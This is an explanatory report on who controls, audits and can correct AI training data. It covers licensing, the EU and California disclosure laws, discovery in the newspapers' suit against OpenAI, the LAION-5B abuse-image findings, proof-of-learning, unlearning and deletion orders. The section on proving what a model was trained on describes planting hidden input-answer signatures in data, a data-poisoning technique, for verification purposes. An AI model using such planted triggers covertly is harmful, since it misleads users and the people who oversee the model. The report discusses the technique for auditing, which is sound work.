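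Finally, a developer can train in a country with more permissive law. The Getty ruling leaves this option open for models offered in Britain. The EU tries to prevent this by applying the copyright provisions of its AI Act beyond its borders, but Cooper and colleagues consider that legally doubtful. They also cite research that countries with less restrictive copyright tend to do better in AI innovation, though those countries may well have other advantages. Small developers can also rent processors abroad, but large ones can more easily afford lawyers to compare countries' rules.

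### Synthetic data and simulated tasks

Rightsholders would control less of the data developers need if models could learn mainly from text that other models wrote. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does not give the proportion of their training data that is synthetic.

The Olmo 3 documentation reports that synthetic sources made up about half of the short mid-training stage, but only about 1% of all the text used up to that point. Reports from 2026 on smaller models, including MobileLLM-R2 and the German-English model Soofi S, also describe large collections from the web. Human text still makes up most of pre-training where developers publish the details, but frontier developers may use a very different mix.

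Counting tokens understates the change, however, because a short late stage of training can greatly affect what a model can do. For reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the developer needs problems and a way to check the answers, such as a program that runs the model's code, but not thousands of worked solutions written by people. This weakens the position of people who write such solutions more than that of people who report news or describe their own lives.

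Cooper and colleagues warn that synthetic data depends on the quality of the real data behind it, and that repeated training on models' output can make later models worse. The warning is convincing for unchecked prose but applies less to tasks where a program can reject wrong answers.

Synthetic data does not necessarily help new developers, because the best of it tends to come from the strongest models. The companies that own those models can train on the output freely, but their terms of service forbid competitors to do so. Some bargaining power would therefore move from authors to these companies, except where a strong model is available under a permissive licence.

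Reddit's next contracts will be a useful test of what new human text is still worth. Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI* described early talks in which Reddit asked for variable prices instead of a fixed fee. Reddit's "other revenue", which is mostly licensing, was $130 million in the first nine months of 2026. As of September it had contracts for only $30.5 million in 2027, according to Mythos' *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, which cites the company's filings. If developers renew at higher prices, it will mean they still need what people write on Reddit.

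### Which arrangements would let more developers in

*Property rights* in published work would probably reduce the number of developers able to train a frontier model. Existing deals are too expensive for a small company, and finding millions of authors would cost even more. This is an inference, because no frontier developer has yet had to train under a strict permission rule. The opt-out experiment suggests that small developers could still build reasonable general models from the remaining data, so they might fall behind mainly in medicine and other specialised fields. Property rights in personal data could have the opposite effect if users sold their conversations to newcomers, but this is also an inference, based on Jones and Tonetti's model.

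Under *collective licensing*, who could train a frontier model depends on the tariff. The small developer in the example could afford a 1% royalty but not a $50 million fee. We can only guess whether a voluntary society could persuade a large developer to accept a royalty, since no frontier developer is publicly known to have taken a training licence from one. A statutory licence at a percentage of revenue looks more likely to let more developers train, because no owner could refuse a newcomer and every developer would get the legal certainty that large companies now buy through separate deals.

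A *data trust* that sold access to its members' work would affect market entry much as a collecting society does, unless its trustees chose to favour small developers. The national trust proposed by Chan and colleagues could do more to help new developers enter, because it would give every developer the same documented collection in return for a share of revenue. But its audits would burden small companies more than large ones, and large companies could ignore the trust unless the law made them join. These are inferences from a proposal, since none of the pilots negotiated with a frontier developer.

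The evidence is most direct for the *commons*, because researchers have already trained working models on openly licensed text. A commons clearly lets more people train small models. At the frontier, however, a company with a huge computing cluster can use the same free text and add its own licensed and private data, so a commons would probably produce new frontier developers only if somebody also paid for the computing.

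## Who could check what a model was trained on?

An outsider can read a description of the training data, search the data itself, or verify that the model people are using was trained on that data and nothing else. The baker with the sourdough essay would learn something different from each check. A developer can allow one of them and make the others impossible.

| Check | What the baker could learn | What she still would not know |
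|---|---|---|
| Read a description | The developer collected web pages, perhaps from some named sites | Whether her essay was among them |
| Search the data | Her essay is, or is not, in the files the developer shows her | Whether the developer also used other files |
| Verify the model | The model came from those files alone | Whether using them was lawful or sensible |

### Descriptions of the data

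Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template, they name the large public datasets they used, describe private ones in general terms, and list the web domains that supplied the most content. For large companies, the list covers the top 10% of domains, so the baker's small site would probably not be on it.

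Under the Act, the Commission could start fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to describe models they released before the duty began. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer, but under the Act's preamble it should not check each work in the training data for copyright compliance. The office can easily see whether a developer has published a summary, but it would need the underlying data to check the summary's accuracy. The AI Accountability Lab's low score for Anthropic's summary is based on how much the company disclosed and does not measure accuracy.

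California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to disclose whether their datasets contain copyrighted works or personal information, whether they bought or licensed the data, when they collected it, and whether they used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own, so anyone enforcing it would probably have to use the state's unfair competition law. xAI's appeal, based partly on trade secrecy, could still weaken AB 2013.

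Companies have been voluntarily disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scorecard from Stanford and other universities, gave developers an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers added questions about data acquisition and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some of the decline was real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Training data was a weak area in every edition, even in 2024, when scores were higher.

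### Inspection through a lawsuit

A copyright owner who sues can get more than a description of the training data. American courts make each side hand over relevant evidence, a process called *discovery*. The newspapers suing OpenAI and Microsoft have used it to search training datasets that the public has never seen.

*Stipulation and Order Re* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) publicly sets out the rules for one of these inspections, in which Microsoft agreed to show the newspapers data for post-training OpenAI's models. The newspapers' lawyers and experts work in a secure room, on a laptop that Microsoft has set up. They must give five days' notice, show photo identification and sign a log. They may not bring in phones, cameras or drives, and Microsoft may watch them from outside the room.

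They can search the data and record how often something appears, but they cannot copy the data into their notes. If they need an extract for a court filing, they can request a printout, and Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object. All of it is labelled "attorneys' eyes only", which normally means the clients cannot see it.

The inspection of OpenAI's data went badly, and the two sides disagree about why. The newspapers gave their account in a motion for sanctions filed in July (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In February 2024, the Times asked for a list of every item in the training datasets. That September, OpenAI told the court it had no efficient way to search them. It offered a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the newspapers could run searches themselves.

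According to the motion, there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and OpenAI refused to install some of the newspapers' software. In November OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* argues instead that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI maintains that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

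The newspapers then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf. In April 2026 they questioned an OpenAI employee for the second time, and concluded that the company had been able to search for their articles all along and had already done so. OpenAI answered their sanctions motion in August, calling its conduct routine for a heavily litigated case and accusing the newspapers of mischaracterising events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

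Outsiders can't tell who is right. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that the public court documents leave out most of the employee's testimony. Even the magistrate judge's order about that testimony (Wang, 2026) has a blank where it describes the contents of an OpenAI filter.

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT conversations, to see how often the chatbot repeated their articles. The court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI fought the order on behalf of users who, it argued, had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It then delivered the conversations with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made them unusable, and supplied a more readable version in January 2026. The privacy problem is real whatever OpenAI's motives were, because people tell chatbots about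 their health, families and employers, and an audit of their conversations can expose that information.

Discovery helps the parties much more than the public. The newspapers' experts look for their clients' articles, not for the baker's essay, leaked medical records or instructions for making a weapon. They generally cannot publish what they find unless it comes out in court, and a settlement can end the search before then. Few authors could afford discovery. The News Plaintiffs count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings in their dispute over evidence, besides repeated flights across the country. Still, court papers have revealed a good deal that developers did not volunteer, including how much Anthropic and Meta downloaded from pirate libraries.

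### Do lawsuits make developers more secretive?

Plaintiffs can use anything a developer publishes about its data in a lawsuit against it. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed its training datasets, including the pirated collection Books3. Writers who sued Meta that July relied on the list. Eleven days after the suit, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

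People who build open datasets think this pattern is general. Stella Biderman heads EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that helped create the Common Pile. When the dataset came out in June 2025, she wrote that lawsuits had barely changed where companies get their data but had made them much less open about it. Researchers at some companies had told her that lawsuits prevented them from publishing work on data.

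The evidence that copyright suits discourage disclosure is incomplete. Meta must have written much of the Llama 2 paper before authors sued it, although other AI companies were already facing copyright claims. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's data in March 2023, and xAI's objection to the California law also concerns competitors. Anthropic rose to second place among the six companies that the transparency index has followed since 2023, even though authors had sued it in 2024, but this is a weak counterexample because the index covers far more than data.

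Litigation is probably one of several reasons developers keep their training data secret. If so, stronger property rights would help auditing by letting more owners force a search in court, but hinder it by leading developers to publish less. A statutory licence would remove much of the legal risk of admitting to a particular source, but not the commercial value of keeping it secret. A legislature could also let courts presume that a developer used a work unless its records show otherwise, so that poor records would hurt the developer's case instead of helping it.

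### Reporting and audit clauses

Under a collective licence, the society needs a report of which works the developer used so that it can divide the fee. An *audit clause*, common in music and software contracts, lets it check the report. These clauses usually let the licensor send an accountant to inspect the customer's records, at the licensor's expense unless the accountant finds a large underpayment.

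An auditor of training data could compare a sample of the files with the list of licensed works. If she draws 300 passages at random, giving every token the same chance of selection, and finds a licence for each, she can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the data is unlicensed. But 1% of 10 trillion tokens is 100 billion tokens, as much text as 670,000 novels. A larger sample would narrow the range, and the auditor could also search for particular works the society suspects are in the data.

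A sample can show that the files on the developer's server match its report, but not that these are the files it used for training. The *Bartz* settlement similarly left the public with no way to test Anthropic's statement that it did not train its commercial models on files from the two pirate libraries.

A data trust could ask for more than a society would. The audits that Chan and colleagues suggest for their national trust would check whether a model's answers are good enough and whether its filters catch poor ones. A society that only wants its fees has little use for such audits. Trustees could also write into the contract that they will publish the auditor's findings, which would help people who are not beneficiaries. A developer that fears lawsuits would resist that term, so only a trust whose data the developer badly needs could insist on it.

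A certifier can check a model's training data without the licensor taking part. Fairly Trained, for example, certifies models whose developers licensed their training data. Perry and colleagues object that certifiers audit a training set only after the fact. Certification is also voluntary, so a developer that wants to hide what it used can choose not to apply.

### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

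Anyone can search an open dataset without a contract or a lawsuit. LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl's archive. The dataset held 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with a caption for each, but not the images themselves. Stability AI helped fund the project, and developers used parts of the dataset to train the Stable Diffusion image generators.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the images that LAION links to for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Child protection organisations keep databases of fingerprints, codes that software computes from known abuse images. Thiel compared the linked images with those fingerprints. He also searched for pictures similar to the matches and used classifiers to find abuse images that were not yet in any database.

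Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to child protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed those it could. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reports more than 3,000 suspected items and says outside bodies validated about a third of them.

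LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, one day before the report came out, and that an earlier warning would have let it remove the links sooner. The complaint seems fair, since security researchers normally warn an organisation before they publish. But LAION's leaders had already discussed the possibility that their datasets contained such material, in public chats that 404 Media found.

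The repair took eight months. LAION obtained 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus a further list from Thiel. It had computed fingerprints for its own images in early 2023, to stop anyone swapping the pictures behind the links, so it could compare the lists without opening any suspect files. It found and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's report had counted as live. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported might reveal private information about children.

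LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The true number may still be higher, because the count covers only images the organisations already knew about in July 2024. The fingerprints LAION used also match only exact copies of a file, so they could miss a resized copy of a known image.

LAION reissued the dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. Users must now state their affiliation and accept conditions to get it, which moves it slightly from open access towards a governed commons. One version leaves out about 65 million links that a filter marked as risky, and the other leaves out about 176 million. Someone can clean an old copy by comparing the old list with the new one, but because LAION removed millions of links, they cannot tell which few thousand were illegal.

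The new dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released by the company Runway, was still downloaded more than six million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face in the summer of 2024. It disappeared from the site at the end of August, after IEEE Spectrum asked why it was there (*Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?*, 2024). Hugging Face said it had not removed the model, and another site, Civitai, kept offering it along with hundreds of derivatives.

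Thiel wanted distributors to withdraw such "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In November 2024, the child safety organisation Thorn (2024) found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to make abuse images in criminal communities. Thorn blames the illegal training images only in part, because the model had also learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, and users had trained its derivatives on more pornography.

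### The same problem in a closed dataset

Amazon scans public web data for known images of child sexual abuse before training its models. In 2025 it reported more than a million possible finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), an official there told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the volume "begs a lot of questions about where the data is coming from". Amazon replied that it could give no further details of the source, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. After wondering about the figures for months, a researcher at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, now took every report to be a match with a known image.

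In April, Amazon (2026) told a US senator that its staff had reviewed the 1,098,047 reported items and confirmed only 4,376, so the other 99.6% were false positives. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this, because only Amazon had the files. With LAION-5B, by contrast, an outside researcher made the first count and LAION then checked it, although the count and the check relied partly on the same fingerprints.

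Amazon says it removed everything it flagged before training, while LAION's filters let illegal links through to everyone who downloaded the list, so the comparison doesn't show that open datasets are cleaner. Openness made LAION's mistake easier to find, but also easier to spread. LAION also suffered far more public embarrassment than developers who had never let anyone inspect their data, which gives other dataset builders a reason to keep theirs closed.

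### Tracing answers to their sources

If the training data is open, people can also start from a model's answer and search the data for matching text. The Allen Institute for AI released a tool for this, OLMoTrace, in April 2025. It finds long or unusual runs of words in an Olmo model's answer that also occur in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens in a few seconds because the institute has indexed them in advance, much as a search engine indexes the web.

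If Olmo described a sourdough starter using a distinctive phrase from the baker's essay, she could click on the phrase in OLMoTrace and see her own page. She could also use the tool to look for possible sources of a false claim about flour. But OLMoTrace finds only identical wording, so it would miss an idea the model had learned from her essay and rephrased. A match also does not prove that the document caused the answer, since the same words may appear on hundreds of other pages or the model may have generated them without copying.

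Outsiders can see only a closed model's answers. If a model can continue a book word for word for pages, as Llama 3.1 could with *Harry Potter*, the book was almost certainly in its training data. If it can't, the book may still have been there, because models do not memorise most books. Researchers have also tried to detect training documents from how confidently a model predicts them. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tested several of these methods on language models whose training data was public, and found that in most settings the methods did barely better than guessing. The baker therefore cannot reliably tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer used her essay.

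### Proving what a model was trained on

Even a full search of an open dataset does not show that the developer trained only on that dataset. The trust proposed by Chan and colleagues would need proof of exclusive use, because it would license data to developers who promise to use nothing else. They divide the problem into three parts.

The trust would hide *digital signatures* in its data to confirm that a developer had used it. Each signature pairs an input with a secret answer, and the trust edits the data so that a model trained on it will probably give that answer when given that input. Earlier research had shown that changing 0.01% of a set of captioned images could make a model trained on the set give a chosen caption to a chosen picture.

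Suppose the trust plants 20 signatures, and a model that has never seen the data has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each secret answer. That model would get three or more right by chance about once in a million tests. The signatures must be impossible for a developer to find, work after a single pass through the data, and not make the model worse. Chan and colleagues do not know whether any method can meet all these conditions. The signatures also conflict with the trust's promise to document its collection in detail, because the trust could not tell the public which passages it had altered.

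Signatures cannot show whether the developer also used other data. Chan and colleagues would check this with *proof-of-learning*, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and records which data it used between checkpoints. The trust tests whether the starting weights look random, as they should if the developer did not start from an already trained model. It then repeats some stretches of training with the recorded data and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. They should match closely but not exactly, because computer hardware introduces small variations.

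Suppose the developer saves enough checkpoints to divide training into 1,000 equal stretches. Repeating all of them would cost as much as training the model again, so the trust has to sample. It might repeat 20 stretches, chosen at random.

| Stretches with undeclared data | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | More than 99.99% |
| 50 | About 64% |
| 5 | About 10% |

Checking 20 stretches would add 2% to the cost of training, or $55,000 for a model like Olmo 3. To have a 95% chance of catching the developer in the last row, the trust would have to repeat about 45% of the training, which would cost more than $1.2 million. A frontier model would cost far more to check. Jia's team suggested concentrating on the stretches where the weights changed most, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no method of choosing stretches has a formal guarantee.

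The last part is to confirm that the public is using the model the trust checked. If the developer rents computers from a cloud company, the trust can give that company a code computed from the approved weights, and the company can refuse to run any model whose code differs. If the developer runs its own computers, the trust can ask the approved model and the public model the same unusual questions and compare the probabilities they assign to possible answers. This requires the trust, or someone it relies on, to have the approved weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little if only the developer has them.

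They also accept that a determined developer might get round some of the checks, that the trust would need expensive engineers, and that it could not keep track of every small team training a model on scraped pages. Another difficulty has grown since they wrote in 2023, because developers now train on a great deal of text from other models. A promise to use only the trust's data would rule out methods developers depend on. If the trust allowed synthetic text, its records could be accurate and still not show whose work lay behind that text. Perry and colleagues list a similar question as unsolved, which is whose work a model rests on when someone adapts it from others.

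Later research has made parts of the scheme more exact or reduced the computing they need. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud based a check on the fact that a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. A checker can test whether each checkpoint shows this brief improvement on the data the developer claims to have just used, which takes much less computing than repeating the training. The method caught many kinds of false training records in tests on fairly small language models, but could miss small amounts of undeclared data.

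In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh dealt with the variation between machines by having the original trainer record how it rounded certain numbers, so that a checker with a different type of processor could reproduce the result exactly. They demonstrated this on a language model with 117 million weights, less than 1% of the size of the largest Olmo 3 model.

Cryptographers are working on ways to prove what a model was trained on without revealing the data or the weights, and such proofs would answer developers' main objection to being checked. In another 2024 paper, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced one for an image model with 10 million weights, but it took about 15 minutes per training step. A large language model has thousands of times as many weights and takes many thousands of steps to train.

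All these methods except the statistical tests on a model's answers need records that the developer makes during training. A law or licence requiring developers to keep their checkpoints and data logs would be useful even before the methods are ready for frontier models, since nobody can reconstruct the records afterwards.

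## Who could have a trained model corrected?

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to Fortune (2025). The story was false, but it included his full name and some details that resembled his real life.

The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him in March 2025. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called him a murderer, but noyb said the false information was still in the system, according to Dawn (2025). Both could be true, because a developer can correct a model's training data, weights or behaviour without correcting the other two.

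| What the developer corrects | What it could do for Holmen | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | Remove any page that makes the accusation | Models trained earlier stay the same |
| The weights | Train the model further until it stops linking his name to murder | A differently worded question may bring the story back |
| The behaviour | Look him up on the web, or block the false answer | The model may repeat the story when search is off |

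A language model can assemble a false accusation from accurate text about other people, so there may be no false page to remove. If a newspaper printed the accusation and later withdrew it, the withdrawal could change the next dataset but not a model already trained on the original article.

### Ways to change a trained model

Researchers call retraining from scratch the gold standard for removing a document's influence, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it guarantees less than it seems to. The developer must first find every copy of the material, including copies that appear inside other works. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were personal photographs that showed him. Even if the developer removes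 every copy, a model can generate things that were not in its training data, so a chatbot retrained without a single page about Holmen could still falsely say that he committed a crime.

Retraining is also slow. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a request to delete personal data, or 90 with an extension. Training Olmo 3's largest model took about 56 days. A developer could save up requests and retrain once for all of them, but some people would then wait a long time.

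Removing a document takes less computation if the model was trained in separable parts. In a method that Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, the developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Removing one document then requires retraining only one model, or 5% of the work of retraining them all. But if 20 people each want one document removed, and the documents are scattered at random, the requests will affect about 13 parts on average, or 64% of the work. A hundred requests would affect nearly all the parts. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer cannot apply such methods to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

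*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that lets data owners withdraw. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model with several modules and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The team trained a public model on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then copies part of it as a new module and trains the copy on their own files, alongside the frozen original. Because every new module trains alongside the same original, the modules work together when combined. The owners never hand over their text. If one of them withdraws, the operator deletes that owner's module and its router entry, and the rest of the model runs without further training.

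The team tested this on seven collections that stood in for private ones, including news, Reddit posts and computer code. Adding all seven raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on anything else.

The design has drawbacks. In a smaller test with three added collections, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, using about twice as much computing, scored 51.5. One version of FlexOlmo also needed 2.5 times as much computing as an ordinary model to produce an answer.

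An owner can withdraw a module but not a single document. Training a module on 50 billion tokens, as the team did, would take roughly 1,800 processor-hours, or about $3,700 at the rate implied by Olmo 3's costs. A newspaper group could afford its own module, but the baker's essays would have to share one with the work of thousands of other people. Removing a module also leaves any copies of the same text in the public web data. The best version of FlexOlmo included a last step that tuned the router with all the modules in place, which could leave a faint trace of a module removed later. Without that step, the average score was 51.3.

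Owners who contribute a module also expose a little of their data. When Shi and colleagues prompted the combined model with the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents from its training data, it continued 0.7% of them almost word for word. A model that had not been trained on the documents did so for 0.1%.

An output filter, which checks answers before users see them, is much cheaper than any of this. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the operator may have to keep the information it wants to block so that the filter can recognise it. Filters also block too much. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it had to write the name of Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom it had once generated a false accusation of harassment. The block also kept it from discussing his published work.

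### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

*Approximate unlearning* adjusts a trained model's weights, often through brief further training that makes the unwanted answers less likely. It costs far less than retraining, but the developer needs some evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

Recent studies suggest that a model often retains knowledge it was supposed to unlearn. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that only stop a model from giving certain answers from methods that reduce the knowledge in its internal representations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). It puts most of the common methods that adjust weights in the first group. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that existing methods suppressed sensitive answers but left the underlying knowledge in the representations.

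Another test is to train the altered model on the removed material again and see how quickly the knowledge returns. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran this test on a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about invented people. With three common unlearning methods, the model quickly recovered the facts. The paper's own method held up better, though not as well as retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that most methods fail this way because they change the dominant patterns in a model's representations, which further training easily restores. Changing the minor patterns instead made recovery harder.

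A model may also be able to infer a fact that the developer has removed. For example, if the developer removes the fact that Anna is Ben's aunt but leaves the fact that her brother is Ben's father, the model can infer the first from the second. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises standard tests for not accounting for this.

Most of these papers propose a new method, which gives researchers a reason to stress the failures of older ones. Results for invented people also may not carry over to the information a frontier model holds about real ones. But the papers used different tests, and their results agree that a model's failure to produce information is weak evidence that the information has been removed. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Holmen mainly needs ChatGPT to stop generating accusations against him, and reliable suppression would do that. Suppression is much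 less useful against dangerous knowledge in a model that anyone can download and train further.

### What a copyright owner can demand

Copyright owners who win in court usually get money, but American law also allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies and of "articles by means of which" someone could make more. The New York Times relies on this provision in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft to ask for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its work. The phrase about articles might cover a model that can reproduce the newspaper's text even if the court decides that the model is not itself a copy.

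Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, found that no court had yet ruled on a request to delete a model. He is wary of granting such requests automatically. A "no bad bytes" rule, as he calls it, would require courts to destroy any model trained even partly on unlawful data, including a model worth billions, over one essay that made no difference to it. People with minor claims could use that threat to demand large settlements. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) adds that deletion wastes all the computing used in training, whereas a developer banned from using a model could store it in case the developer later obtained a licence.

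Conversely, Yoon and colleagues worry that a company that has to delete only its source files keeps the abilities its model gained from them, so breaking the law may cost less than buying a licence. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to delete only files, but it also cost the company $1.5 billion, so deleting the model is not the only possible deterrent.

Wilf-Townsend wants judges to consider how culpable the developer was, how much deletion would harm each side and the public, and whether a narrower remedy would work. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) similarly proposes keeping destruction for exceptional cases. A court could instead order the developer to switch off only the affected modules of a mixture of experts, or to pay a continuing royalty if a ban would be disproportionate. This is sensible, but switching off modules works only if the developer has kept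 different owners' data in different modules, as FlexOlmo does. In an ordinary mixture of experts, what the model learned from one newspaper may be spread over many modules. A court that wants to leave such a model running may therefore have little to offer the owner except money.

### Erasure and rectification

Holmen does not have to own anything to use his GDPR rights to correction and erasure. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate. noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. noyb had already filed a complaint in Austria in 2024 over wrong answers that it said OpenAI could not correct.

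The Norwegian complaint later moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in October 2026, 19 months after noyb filed it. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a made-up answer counts as personal data if it appears factual, but not if it appears fictional. Holmen has a strong case under that test because ChatGPT presented the invented murders as fact.

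It is less clear whether these rights extend to the weights. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so people can demand changes to a system's answers but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board decided later that year that the answer depends on the model, and accepted that a regulator might order the erasure of a whole dataset or of the model if that was proportionate. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum points out that the right to erasure was not written with machine learning in mind, and that the GDPR makes exceptions where compliance would take disproportionate effort. A developer can easily argue that the effort is disproportionate when the request comes from one person.

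Correcting only what users see has a precedent. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Google had to hide certain results from searches on a person's name in EU countries. Bogen and colleagues note that the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying information. A similar rule would give Holmen most of what he needs. It would not help someone who objects to a developer training on their medical history at all, because removing the data from the training set matters more to that person than correcting any particular answer.

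Regulators have more influence before training begins. In 2024 Meta delayed training on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to. The commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, describes recent talks with global technology companies about AI agents and related model training. But these powers could shrink. In September 2026 noyb criticised a leaked proposal to EU governments, saying it would put AI companies' commercial interests ahead of people's data rights.

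### Deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models. It has announced orders against the photo app Everalbum, the weight-loss company WW International and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, and Wilf-Townsend documents several more.

| Company | Year of order | Data | What the company had to delete |
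|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Facebook users' personal information | The data and any algorithm derived from it |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Photographs and videos in a storage app | Files from closed accounts, and face recognition models |
| WW International | 2022 | Children's details from a weight-loss app | The data and any algorithm derived from it |
| Ring | 2023 | Customers' camera recordings | Recordings, and derived models unless deletion was technically infeasible |
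| Amazon (Alexa) | 2023 | Children's voice recordings | No existing models, but deleted recordings may not go into new ones |
| Rite Aid | 2024 | Shoppers' faces | Images and derived models, including those held by third parties |

None of these cases involved a frontier model. A company that deletes a face recognition system loses one product, whereas deleting a frontier model could disrupt millions of customers who had nothing to do with the violation.

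Compliance with a deletion order is also difficult to verify. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Its successor, Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted them, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the force of a deletion order depends on whether someone can independently verify compliance, and that an agency with continuing supervision may be better able to do this than a court.

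The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against the AI writing company Rytr, partly because it considered the order too burdensome, according to Krawiec, a lawyer at Skadden. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) connects his remark with a settlement released the same day. The settlement concerned the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition, and it did not require any deletion.

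Clarifai deleted 3 million photographs anyway and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. The deletion came 12 years after the transfer, following a newspaper investigation, an FTC case and political criticism of the settlement. The people in the photographs could not have ordered the deletion themselves, because only the FTC can bring a case under the statute it used.

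### What licences, trusts and commons could add

A contract can give contributors powers that the law does not. A right to withdraw work from future versions only, much like the Alexa order, is the easiest for a developer to accept. The developer keeps its current model but leaves the work out of the next one. If it replaces its models every year, the old model might be out of use within a year or two.

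This works only if the developer neither starts from the old weights nor trains the new model on text the old one generated. Otherwise, the withdrawn work would still have some influence. A careful licence would cover both cases. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* proposes a rebuttable legal presumption against the developer in disputes over such recursive training.

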